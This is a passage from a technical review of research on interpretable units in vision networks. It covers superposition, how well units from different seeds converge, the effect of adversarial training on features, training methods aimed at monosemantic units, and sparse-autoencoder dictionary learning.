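Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found that some rotations also reduce accuracy. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, rotated one layer's values before the activation function, froze the layer and retrained everything after it. They then repeated this for each following layer in turn. The later layers could not undo the damage, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. Some information was lost because the rotation came before the activation function. In the earlier AlexNet experiment, the next layer could reverse the rotation because it was applied after the activation function.

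Neither experiment tests the conjecture directly, because both rotated a trained layer in a single step, and the conjecture is about gradual rotation while all the weights can still adapt. Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed that batch normalization spreads information about classes over more units in AlexNet, but this could happen without any rotation. No published study seems to have run a direct test, which would train the same network with and without batch normalization and track how far its features rotate away from the units.

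The harm from batch normalization may also be specific to AlexNet or to the concept count. ResNet uses batch normalization, yet it had the most unique detectors of the five architectures in the Network Dissection comparison.

### Units that change what they detect

Zhou and colleagues also applied Network Dissection at many points while training an AlexNet to recognize scenes. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear in conv5 after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training images. Some units settled earlier, such as unit 138, which already detected snowy mountains at step 2,446.

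Other units changed what they detected. Two of them detected roads before one became a car detector and the other an aeroplane detector, which makes sense if a road is a useful first clue to both. But the researchers found no general progression from simple to complex concepts, and no sign that conv5 units had to detect textures or materials before they could detect objects.

What a unit detects after fine-tuning, in which a trained network continues training on a new task, depends partly on what it detected before. After Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of its 256 conv5 units still detected the same concept. When they fine-tuned a scene network on ImageNet, 135 did. Many of the units that changed switched to a visually similar concept.

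| What the old and new concepts had in common | Units, ImageNet to scenes |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| Nothing clear | 8 |

During fine-tuning, two dog detectors became detectors for horses and cows, which are common in scenes such as pastures. A detector for white dogs became a waterfall detector, and in between, the labels that fit it best were "white" and "crystalline". The fine-tuned networks were almost as accurate as networks trained from scratch. So the task does not fully determine what each unit detects, because a network can learn a new task by adapting its existing units.

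### An early peak in interpretability

Zimmermann and colleagues computed the average MIS of a ResNet-50 after each of 100 training epochs, or passes through ImageNet. The score was above chance even before training. It rose to about 0.93 after one epoch, mainly because of the later layers, and then declined while accuracy kept rising.

Unlike the comparison of 835 networks, this single run kept the architecture, data and training method the same. But accuracy and training time rose together, so either could explain the decline.

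Zimmermann and colleagues hypothesise that a network can improve fastest at first by learning simple detectors for colours and shapes. Blue, for instance, makes a fish slightly more likely. On this hypothesis, the network later replaces these easily understood detectors with more complex ones that are harder to interpret. The top-activating images of units whose scores fell sharply between the second and last epochs fit this explanation, but the researchers say they have no definite answer.

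The score may explain part of the peak. The units of the untrained network seemed to depend strongly on colour, and they already scored above chance. Images that share a dominant colour are easy to match, and so are images that lack it, so a colour detector should do very well in a forced-choice test. A unit that responds to chairs from every angle might score lower, even if people could describe it well. This would also help reconcile the result with Network Dissection's finding that object detectors appeared in AlexNet as training went on. The peak may also arise because units become more mixed as the network learns more features than it has units.

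A different measurement also changes abruptly at the start of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) tracked class selectivity in a ResNet-50. This compares a unit's average activation on its favourite class, A, with its average on all other classes, B:

selectivity = (A − B) / (A + B)

A unit that responds three times as strongly to its top class as to the others has a selectivity of 0.5. Average selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, then fell quickly over the next three to five epochs in the earlier layers. The timing resembles that of the MIS, but a simple colour detector responds to many classes and should not be very selective. The result therefore confirms that the first epoch is unusual, but not that simple features are the reason.

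Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people to describe units from the first and last epochs without showing them the weakly activating images that let them answer by elimination. If early units score higher only because their images are easy to match, descriptions of the late units should be no worse than descriptions of the early ones.

### Do two seeds produce the same units?

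A network's starting weights are random, so training it again with a new seed gives a different network. Zhou and colleagues trained three more versions of their scene AlexNet with new seeds. These had nearly the same accuracy and similar numbers of detectors, so the overall level of interpretability does not seem to depend much on the seed, at least for this design.

Similar counts don't prove that the copies have the same detectors. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) looked for matching units in four networks based on AlexNet, with ImageNet accuracies of 58.7% to 58.8%. They ran the same images through two of the networks and paired each unit in one with the unit in the same layer of the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

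| Layer | Units with no match above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| conv1 | 17% |
| conv2 | 37% |
| conv3 | 63% |
| conv4 | 92% |
| conv5 | 75% |

The best-matched pairs of units in every layer were almost identical, but most units in the last three layers had no close match. Many of the unmatched units are probably still interpretable, since people could describe most of the conv4 and conv5 units in the scene AlexNet that Bau and colleagues tested. For example, one network might have separate detectors for long-haired and short-haired dogs, while another divides dogs by ear shape.

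Li and colleagues then tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that kept the number of units small. An average of 4.7 units was enough for a good prediction in conv1, and 2.5 in conv2. Small groups of units in the two networks thus carried much the same information but divided it differently. The predictions in conv3 to conv5 were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers did not fully understand why.

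The idea that networks trained on similar data learn very similar features is called universality. Olah and colleagues proposed it in *Zoom In*, an article in the Circuits thread, and Brown and colleagues note that much later research has relied on it. If it is true, an explanation of a curve detector in one network will also help us understand curve detectors in other networks. The AlexNet results support universality for many units in early layers, where curve detectors are found, but much less for single units in deeper layers.

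Brown and colleagues tested whether wider networks match better by widening pairs of small ResNets up to 32 times. They paired the units of the two networks in the best possible way and measured how closely the pairs agreed. Agreement stayed almost constant as width increased. Except in the narrowest networks, it was lower between two trained networks than between two untrained ones. A wider network has room for separate units for more features, so agreement should have improved if a shortage of units were the main reason for mismatches.

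When a second ConvNeXt used the first one's two earliest blocks, frozen, and learned the rest from a new seed, its later units matched the first network's much better. Many differences between deep units may therefore come from arbitrary differences in early layers.

### Can superposition hide shared features?

Two networks can have the same features even if none of their units match. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) illustrates this with networks that mix features differently. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and equally strong. One network's units combine features 1 and 2, features 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's combine features 2 and 3, then 4 and 5. The best-matched units share one of their two features, so their correlation is only 0.5. If one network has a separate unit for each feature and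 the other mixes n features equally in each unit, the best correlation is 1/√n, or about 0.58 for three features.

To see whether training produces such differences, the researchers trained pairs of toy models on 64 known features, using a different seed for each model in a pair. The two models did arrange their shared features differently. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to look for the original features in each model's activations. In models with 16 or 32 units, the recovered features matched between the two models much better than the units had. In models with 8 units, they matched worse, possibly because the two models had stored different features.

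Longon and colleagues repeated the comparison with pairs of ImageNet networks that differed only in their seed. In ResNet-50, the autoencoder features matched better than the units in a deep layer, as expected under superposition, but worse in an intermediate layer. The researchers suggest that features in the intermediate layer may already be fairly separate, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh its benefits. In a vision transformer, the autoencoder features matched better in both layers. But the true features of these networks are unknown, and the researchers acknowledge that the autoencoders might be creating new features instead of separating existing ones.

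Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, showed that the problem also affects methods that don't match units one by one. One common method measures how similar a network's activations are for every pair of images, then correlates these similarities with those from another network. If both networks store the same n uncorrelated features along independent random directions in m units, the formula that they derive gives an expected score of about

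m / (m + n + 1)

when the directions' entries follow a normal distribution. With 1,000 features in 100 units, the score is about 0.09, although the networks have exactly the same features. In simulations, some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than more compressed pairs that shared all of them.

The formula probably exaggerates the effect in real networks. Networks with the same design and data are unlikely to arrange their features independently, and the rotation experiments show that features tend to line up with units. Liu and colleagues accept that similar training could make the arrangements more alike.

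The researchers also tested pairs of pretrained DINO and CLIP vision encoders. In most pairs and layers, autoencoder features from one network predicted the other's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. However, the researchers had trained the autoencoders so that each network's features could reconstruct both networks' activations. This training partly rewards better prediction, so the result is weaker evidence for superposition than the simulations suggest.

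The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its own random seed. Colin and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same activations of each of their six transformers and counted a feature as stable if the second autoencoder found a similar direction. For DINOv2, 83.7% of features were stable, compared with only 50.1% for CLIP. When an autoencoder feature has no match in another network, researchers therefore need to check whether a second autoencoder trained on the same network would also find it.

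## Can a network be trained so that its features are clean?

The tasks and settings compared so far changed interpretability only as a side effect, but researchers have also changed training deliberately to get cleaner features. Adversarial training, the method with the most evidence, began as a defence against attacks, and its effect on features was unexpected. Later methods change a network's layers or its training objective so that each unit has one meaning from the start.

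### Training on the worst small change

An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for people to notice that nevertheless make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by training the network on the worst small change to each image. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) write the aim as

min_θ E[ max_δ L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

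Here the loss L measures the network's error on image x with label y; θ is the network's weights; δ is the change to the pixels; and ε is the largest change allowed. For each batch of images, the program first changes the pixels by gradient ascent to raise the loss, staying within the limit ε, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. Researchers call a network trained this way robust.

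People ignore such small changes. A network that also ignores them should therefore rely on patterns more like the ones people use.

Tsipras and colleagues use a simple task to show why ordinary training doesn't have this effect. The label is +1 or −1, and one input matches it 95% of the time. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak inputs, each with an average of 0.04 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Each is nearly useless alone, but their average gives the right label more than 99.9% of the time, so an accurate classifier will use them. An adversary who shifts every weak input by 0.08 can reverse that average and make the classifier almost always wrong. They proved that any classifier with 99% accuracy on this task is right on at most 19% of inputs under such an attack. Adversarial training makes a linear classifier rely on the one strong input, which gives it 95% accuracy with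 or without the attack.

### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain many patterns like the weak inputs. A feature f with an average of zero is useful if E[y · f(x)] is positive, where x is the image and y is its label, +1 or −1. A useful feature is robust if E[y · f(x)] stays positive after the worst small change to each image, and non-robust otherwise.

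To test whether such features help with classification, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled. They might take a photograph of a dog, choose the class "cat", and change the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the photograph as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although people still saw a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

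| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".)

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new networks had learned something real from changes that people can't see. One objection is that the changes might also make an image look very slightly more like its new class, and a follow-up analysis found a small amount of this leakage in the version with random labels. Leakage can't explain the result in the last row of the table, because every altered dog there might be labeled "cat", and a network that learned from visible shapes would then call real dogs cats.

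*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful these patterns are. It reports that non-robust features extracted from networks trained with labels were of little use to networks trained by self-supervised methods, so these features may be specific to training with labels rather than a general property of photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that if a network relies on non-robust features, an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Constraints that remove speckle from a feature visualization may therefore hide part of what the unit responds to. Researchers would have to change the training to get pictures that are both readable and accurate.

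### Clearer gradients and pictures

Tsipras and colleagues compared robust and ordinary networks by plotting how much each pixel affected the loss. With no processing beyond rescaling and clipping the values for display, the plots looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for robust ones. They also attacked both kinds of network, allowing much larger changes to the images than in training. Attacks on robust networks often produced images that looked like another class, while attacks on ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original. They judged these results by eye, and they call the work on gradients exploratory.

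In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) studied the activations just before the class scores in an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50. They used gradient ascent to produce images that maximised one activation at a time, without the usual constraints. The ordinary network's images often looked meaningless or barely different from the starting image. The robust network's images showed recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs, and each unit produced the same pattern from different starting images. The same patterns appeared in the test photographs that activated the units most. These units are at the end of the network, where GoogLeNet's pictures were mostly collages that people couldn't name.

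The cost in accuracy was large on the full ImageNet.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet, under attack | Restricted ImageNet | Restricted ImageNet, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 0.13% | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.90% | 35.16% | 92.39% | 81.91% |

The attacks could change an image by up to 3, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of 3 spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels shifts each color value by about two of its 256 levels. Training was also slower, because the program took seven gradient steps to find each altered image.

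### Are the units clearer, or only their pictures?

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with people by including a robust ResNet-50 in the 2023 forced-choice experiment. With synthetic pictures as references, people scored significantly higher on it than on any other network except GoogLeNet, which was not adversarially trained. But photographs were more helpful than synthetic pictures, and with them people scored around 80% on all nine networks.

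The improvement is probably mostly in the generated pictures, because scores did not rise with photographs. They should have if adversarial training had made the units respond to patterns that people understand better. Adversarial training makes it harder to raise a unit's activation with speckle, so the search has to produce something visible.

Another experiment by Engstrom and colleagues suggests that the features had changed as well, and its result does not depend on whether anyone finds a synthetic picture readable. They altered a photograph to make its activations in the same late layer match those of an unrelated photograph. In the ordinary network, a change too small to visibly alter the photograph produced a close match. In the robust network, the match stayed poor until the change was much larger than any used in training, and by then the image resembled the other photograph.

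The forced-choice test with photographs could easily miss such a change. Suppose a unit responds to fur and also to an invisible pattern, and training removes its response to the pattern. Photographs of fur explain its highest activations well before and after training, so the score stays the same. Adversarial training may therefore make units less sensitive to invisible patterns but leave them responding to just as many visible things.

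### Could superposition be the cause?

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial examples result from superposition. If they are right, adversarial training should also reduce mixing. When features overlap, an attacker can raise the reading of one feature by changing many others slightly. Suppose the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.05. Changing only the target raises its reading by 0.05. If 50 other features each overlap with it by 0.1, changing them as well adds another 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25. Interference is rarely this large on ordinary inputs, because few features are present at once.

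Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, using toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Making the features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability, except for a temporary dip when the models stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension. Superposition and vulnerability therefore affected each other, at least in models whose features the researchers had defined themselves.

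The evidence from a real convolutional network is weaker. Nobody can count the features in a ResNet-18, so Gorton and Lewis measured how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed its activations. (The paper gives layer widths of 256 to 2,048, which are those of ResNet-50, while ResNet-18's are 64 to 512.) With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks better. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. But a robust network ignores much of the fine detail in an image, so its activations may vary in fewer ways. An autoencoder could then reconstruct them more easily even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

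In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to pick the class with the most evidence, and controlled how many dimensions the networks had for representing the classes. With fewer dimensions than classes, the classes' representations overlapped, and adversarial attacks closely followed the directions predicted from those overlaps. When each class had its own dimension, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

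They also tested vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the class scores. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects on other classes was 0.89 when this layer had 2 dimensions but only 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. Superposition is therefore enough to cause vulnerability, but the researchers say it isn't necessary and may matter less in networks with more room. They mainly measured the directions of output classes, not hidden units.

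Superposition could also explain the experiment with mislabelled images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the small changes contain interfering combinations of useful features, so a new network can learn from them even if people could understand each feature on its own. The two accounts can both be partly right. To choose between them in a real network, researchers would need to change superposition without changing the images, and Gorton and Lewis had no way to do that. Shi and colleagues also note in their 2026 review that the evidence from trained networks relies on proxies. For interpretability, counting mixed units before and after adversarial training would be more informative than measuring either attack success or reconstruction error.

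### One object part for each unit

Some methods define what a clean unit should be and train the network to produce it. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) wanted each unit in the top convolutional layers to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head. Nobody had to label the parts. For a unit with an n-by-n activation map, they made a template for every position μ where the part might appear:

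T_μ(i, j) = τ · max(1 − 4d / n, −1)

Here d is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from position (i, j) to μ, and τ is a small positive constant. On a 14-by-14 map, the template is positive up to three steps from μ and negative farther away. Another template is negative everywhere. The researchers added a loss for each unit, the negative of the mutual information between its activation maps and the templates. This loss is low when images of the unit's assigned category match a single positive template and all other images match the all-negative template. The network also multiplies each map by the template centred on its highest value and removes negative results, which erases activity more than three steps away.

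Zhang and colleagues applied this to AlexNet and three versions of VGG, using 37 animal categories. They measured how well each unit matched labelled parts and whether it stayed in the same place relative to landmarks on the animal. They report that the new units were much more meaningful than ordinary ones on these measures, and they expected a small loss of accuracy. Neither measure used human raters, and the erasing step probably improves the location measure by itself because it removes scattered activity.

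The definition is also restrictive. A unit that detects wheels on both cars and bicycles would count as faulty because it responds to two categories, and so would a curve detector that fires in several places. The researchers applied the loss only to high layers because they assumed that lower layers describe textures. They left out ResNets, whose shortcuts mix the patterns of different units.

### Giving concepts their own axes

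Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) let people choose the meanings in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*. They replace a batch normalization layer with one that transforms the activations z into

Qᵀ W(z − μ)

where μ is the average activation and W is a matrix that whitens the activations, which includes removing the correlations between units. They stay whitened under any rotation Q, so the program is free to choose the rotation that most strongly activates unit j, on average, for example images of concept j. Concept whitening thus lines units up with concepts by using the same freedom to rotate that Zhou and colleagues had blamed for the effect of batch normalization on AlexNet.

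Chen and colleagues report that a trained network given the new layer matched its original accuracy after at most one more pass through the training data. They assessed each unit by how well it separated labelled images of the concepts and by looking at the images that activated it. In an early layer, the "airplane" unit responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, so a unit's chosen name need not describe what it detects.

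The method aligns units only with the concepts someone has supplied, so other units can remain mixed. It also removes correlations between units, which is a problem for concepts that often appear together, such as beds and pillows. Perfect detectors for the two would be correlated, so in a layer whose units are uncorrelated, at least one of the detectors has to respond to something slightly different.

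### Weights that resemble their inputs

*B-cos Networks* (2022) changes the weighted sum itself. An ordinary unit computes ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between its weights w and its input x. As *COMIX* (2025) sets out, a B-cos unit computes

‖w‖ ‖x‖ |cos θ|ᴮ · sign(cos θ)

With B equal to 1, this is the ordinary sum. With B equal to 2, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and one of 0.3 becomes 0.09. A unit can therefore produce a large output only if its weights closely resemble its input, and training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the data. For any one image, all the layers together reduce to a single matrix W(x), and the network's output is W(x) · x. Researchers can display the row of W(x) for a class as a picture of what contributed to that class's score.

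In tests on CIFAR-10, these rows matched the images more closely as B rose from 1 to 2.5. Versions based on common architectures had similar ImageNet accuracy to the ordinary networks. But these results are mainly evidence about explanations of decisions. A unit can still respond to cats in one image and cars in another, even when we have a faithful picture of how each image activated it.

*Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) also tries to make weights resemble the data, by changing the loss. A network trained on handwritten digits with the new loss reached 92.49% accuracy, compared with 92.50% for the usual loss, and its weights looked like images of the digits. But the network had only one layer, so this vision test had no hidden units to interpret.

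### Sparse activity and automatic scores

Recent work has also tried to reduce mixing by limiting how many units can be active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) did this in a language model by keeping only a layer's strongest activations. A second language model read the text that most activated each of 100 random units, described the unit, and used the description to predict whether the unit would respond to new text. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse network, 66.7% for an ordinary network of the same width, and 60.5% for a much narrower one with the same loss. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

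Most of the gain therefore came from sparsity, and little from width. But the sparse network had to be eight times as wide as the ordinary network to reach the same loss. No people took part in the test, and the result may not hold for images, where a feature can be clear without being easy to describe in words.

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) had less success with a vision transformer in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*. They added a loss that encourages related units to lie near one another in the layer. This concentrated the network's causal effects in local groups of units but did not change the monosemanticity scores of single units. They suggest that these scores don't capture a real improvement at the level of groups. That may be so, but the method doesn't help anyone who wants to interpret individual units. The result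 also doesn't test the proposal by Colin and colleagues to train for local features, because by "local" Colin and colleagues meant that a feature fires in a small part of the image.

Researchers have not settled whether training should encourage monosemantic units. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity rose with a model's capacity.

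Zimmermann and colleagues concluded from their human experiment that networks won't become more interpretable unless someone optimises for it explicitly, and they released their data partly to make automatic scores possible. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses automatic scores for clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy to compare training settings, including dropout, sparsity and data augmentation, in ResNet and VGG networks. Researchers can test many settings quickly with such scores, but using them to select networks carries the same risk as training to maximise the MIS. Anyone who trains or selects networks with one measure therefore needs to test the result with people, on a task that wasn't used in training.

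## Can interpretable features be recovered from units that are not?

Researchers can also leave a trained network unchanged and look for a better description of its activity. A garbled unit may mix several features that can still be separated using the other units in its layer. Some combination of units should then respond to only one of those features. Dictionary learning searches for such combinations, and since 2023 researchers have tested whether the ones it finds are easier to understand than single units.

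### How dictionary learning works

Suppose a layer has three units, and their activations are (1, 1, 0) for a cat, (1, 0, 1) for a car and (0, 1, 1) for a tree. Every unit responds to two unrelated things, but each object has its own direction. A photograph of a cat next to a car gives (2, 1, 1), which is the sum of the cat and car directions. No other mixture of the three directions produces it. The list of directions is called the dictionary, each direction is an element, and the amounts of each in the mixture (here 1, 1 and 0) are the codes.

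In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), the method behind CRAFT and the CoinRun features, looks for them in the table of recorded activations, A:

minimise ‖A − ZDᵀ‖, with Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0

D holds the elements, Z holds the codes, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Because no entry can be negative, elements cannot cancel one another. This constraint tends to leave many codes at or near zero, and it also suits activations after a ReLU.

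A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to compute the codes. For an activation x, it computes codes z and a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training minimises

L = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the codes and λ sets how strongly training favours small ones. The columns of W₂ are the elements. There are usually more of them than units, so the dictionary has room for features in superposition. Some versions keep only the K largest codes and need no penalty.

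*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats these methods as ways of solving the same problem, reconstructing A from ZDᵀ, under different restrictions.

| Method | Restriction |
|---|---|
| K-means clustering | Each activation uses exactly one element |
| Principal component analysis | The elements are at right angles to one another |
| NMF | Codes and elements are never negative |
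| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes the codes, and few are active at once |

In four vision models, including the convolutional ConvNeXt, sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately than the older methods did with the same number of active elements. But accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that people can understand the elements.

### Do people understand the new directions better?

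*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; revised March 2026) tested this with the forced-choice test. The study recruited 481 people, who gave 16,835 responses. Its results are based on the 392 people who passed the attention checks and met the other requirements. Half of the conditions used single units and half used directions found by NMF.

The researchers took 80 units from 43 layers of a ResNet50 and 80 from 11 layers of a VGG16. For each unit, they collected the 300 images that activated it most and used CRAFT to find ten elements in the whole layer's activations on those images. They kept the element that was most often the strongest of the ten. Each person then did 40 trials of the test, each on a different unit or element, with strongly activating and contrasting photographs as references.

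In the first experiment, participants could solve some trials by elimination, a strategy whose effect the same group later measured. In one such trial, the contrasting images showed monkeys. For the second experiment, the researchers searched the 400 least activating images for contrasting images with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating ones. If there were too few, they used broader categories. This worked for all but one unit, which they dropped. The third experiment repeated the procedure on VGG16.

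| Experiment | Network | Contrasting images matched by label | Correct with units | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did significantly better with directions in all three experiments. Matching the labels increased this advantage on ResNet50 from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, so grouping images by subject probably doesn't explain it. But Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and concluded that the matching had only partly solved the problem.

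The directions also mattered to the networks' decisions. The researchers estimated how sensitive the class scores were to each unit and each direction. They found no significant difference between the two in ResNet50, while in VGG16 the scores were slightly more sensitive to directions.

Colin and colleagues tested only one direction for each unit, the most frequent of ten elements, which limits what their result shows. Suppose a unit responds to cats in 60% of its top images and to cars in the rest. The most frequent element is then probably the one for cats, which people will find easy to recognise. The researchers expected some of the other nine elements to contain only noise. The experiment therefore shows that a garbled unit often contributes to at least one clearer direction, but not that everything the unit does can be divided into clear parts. Colin and colleagues also point out that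 they did not test dictionaries learned from a layer's full range of activity.

### Depth, and a ranking that changes

Directions from deeper layers were easier to understand. For directions, the correlation between a layer's depth and people's scores was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For units it was 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of directions grows with depth. The trend is plausible, but a significant correlation for directions and a non-significant one for units don't prove that the two correlations differ. A rough calculation that treats the two sets of scores as independent tests the difference and gives p-values of about 0.09 in ResNet50 and 0.34 in VGG16.

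The choice of basis also affected which network looked more interpretable. With units, VGG16 and ResNet50 were effectively tied, at 77.1% and 76.2%. With directions, ResNet50 led by 85.1% to 81.5% (p = 0.016, apparently from a one-sided test). On the machine interpretability score (MIS), which uses units, VGG16 had led by 89.27% to 87.40%.

To explain the change, Colin and colleagues measured how close the directions were to single units. For a direction d in a layer of p units, they used the Hoyer index:

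H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Take a layer of 16 units, so that √p is 4. If d has a weight of 1 on one unit and 0 on the rest, both norms are 1 and the index is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1. If d has a weight of 1 on each of four units, ‖d‖₁ is 4 and ‖d‖₂ is 2, so the index is (4 − 2) / 3, or about 0.67. If all 16 weights are equal, it is 0.

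The average index was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, a significant difference. Both values are far from that of a single unit. In a layer of 256 units, a direction spread evenly over 100 units would have an index of 0.40, and one spread evenly over about 86 would have an index of 0.45. Colin and colleagues infer that ResNet50 has more superposition than VGG16, so tests of single units underestimate how interpretable it is.

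That inference is less certain than the scores. A feature can be spread over many units without overlapping any other feature, for example when a network stores it redundantly. The index also depends on width (the same four units would score 0.86 in a layer of 64), so different layer widths could contribute to the gap between the networks. The ranking comes from 80 units per network, and the published intervals describe variation between participants, so another sample of units might give a different lead. Even so, a ranking based on units evidently need not hold for directions.

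### The missing curve detectors

GoogLeNet's layer 3b has units that detect curves, but no unit responds to curves at certain orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing detectors with sparse autoencoders. She trained them on activations from five early layers, and the autoencoder for 3b had eight times as many elements as the layer has units. To test the elements, she showed the network artificial curves of many orientations and radii, as earlier researchers had done to test the units. Some elements closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations that no unit responds to.

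The network therefore represented these curves in combinations of units. Anyone who examined the units one at a time would have concluded that the network could not detect them.

Gorton also found autoencoder features that seemed to separate mixed units. Earlier researchers could not categorise unit 44 of the second convolutional layer. The autoencoder divided it into features for brightness gradients in several directions, colour contrast and complex striped patterns. Another unit, in 3b, responded to boundaries, but more strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder divided it into a general boundary detector and one for fur. Gorton looked at images from ten levels of activation, not only the highest, to avoid being misled by extreme cases.

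A unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations was harder to separate. The autoencoder split it mainly into three elements, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty λ. The double-curve element became weaker and the single-curve elements stronger. This makes sense, because the penalty is larger when two elements represent one curve than when one does.

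But the penalty can also favour the wrong answer. If two features at right angles often occur together, each with a strength of 1, separate elements add 2λ to the loss on those images, while one combined element adds only about 1.41λ. So we can't tell whether the network uses the separate features or the combined one just from seeing the dictionary change with λ.

Gorton describes the work as a very early report of examples, and doesn't claim to have tested systematically how often autoencoders help. She had trained on only one of layer 3b's parallel branches because she expected each feature to stay within a branch, but autoencoders trained on the whole layer showed that many features were probably spread over several. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the branch she had studied. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse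 autoencoders* (2025) later reported examples of features spread over more than one layer. So a dictionary can miss features because it covers too little of the network.

### Why did the automatic score show less improvement?

In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues used the MIS to compare units with elements of sparse autoencoders and reported no systematic difference. The main comparison used one branch of GoogLeNet's layer 4b. The units there already had an average MIS of 0.912, and the elements of two kinds of autoencoder scored about the same as the units.

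They obtained a different result in a layer of ResNet50 whose units had an average score of only 0.854. An autoencoder with ten times as many elements as units raised the average to 0.892 when an average of 233 elements were active at once, and to 0.922 when 41 were. The larger gain, 0.068, is more than half the range between the highest and lowest averages of the 835 networks they had ranked. The overall finding of "no systematic difference" therefore does not reflect the clear improvement in this layer, which had more room for one.

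The choice of layer probably explains much of the disagreement with the human study. GoogLeNet's layer 4b comes before the layers where units noticeably mix unrelated things, so there may have been little to separate. Colin and colleagues sampled units from 43 layers of ResNet50, including deep ones.

An average score also can't reflect the kind of improvement that Gorton found. If a dictionary adds a curve detector for a missing orientation, and the new detector is as clear as the old ones, the average stays the same even though we have learned more about what the network can detect.

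*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) also found an advantage for directions over units, even with an automatic score. The study examined an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 and scored each direction by the average similarity of its five top-activating images. Elements of a sparse autoencoder scored higher than units, and K-means clusters scored higher still. This was true with 128, 256 or 512 clusters for the layer's 256 units, and clustering helped with both the clearer and the less clear half of the units. The clusters also did better than units in a simulated forced-choice test with less extreme images.

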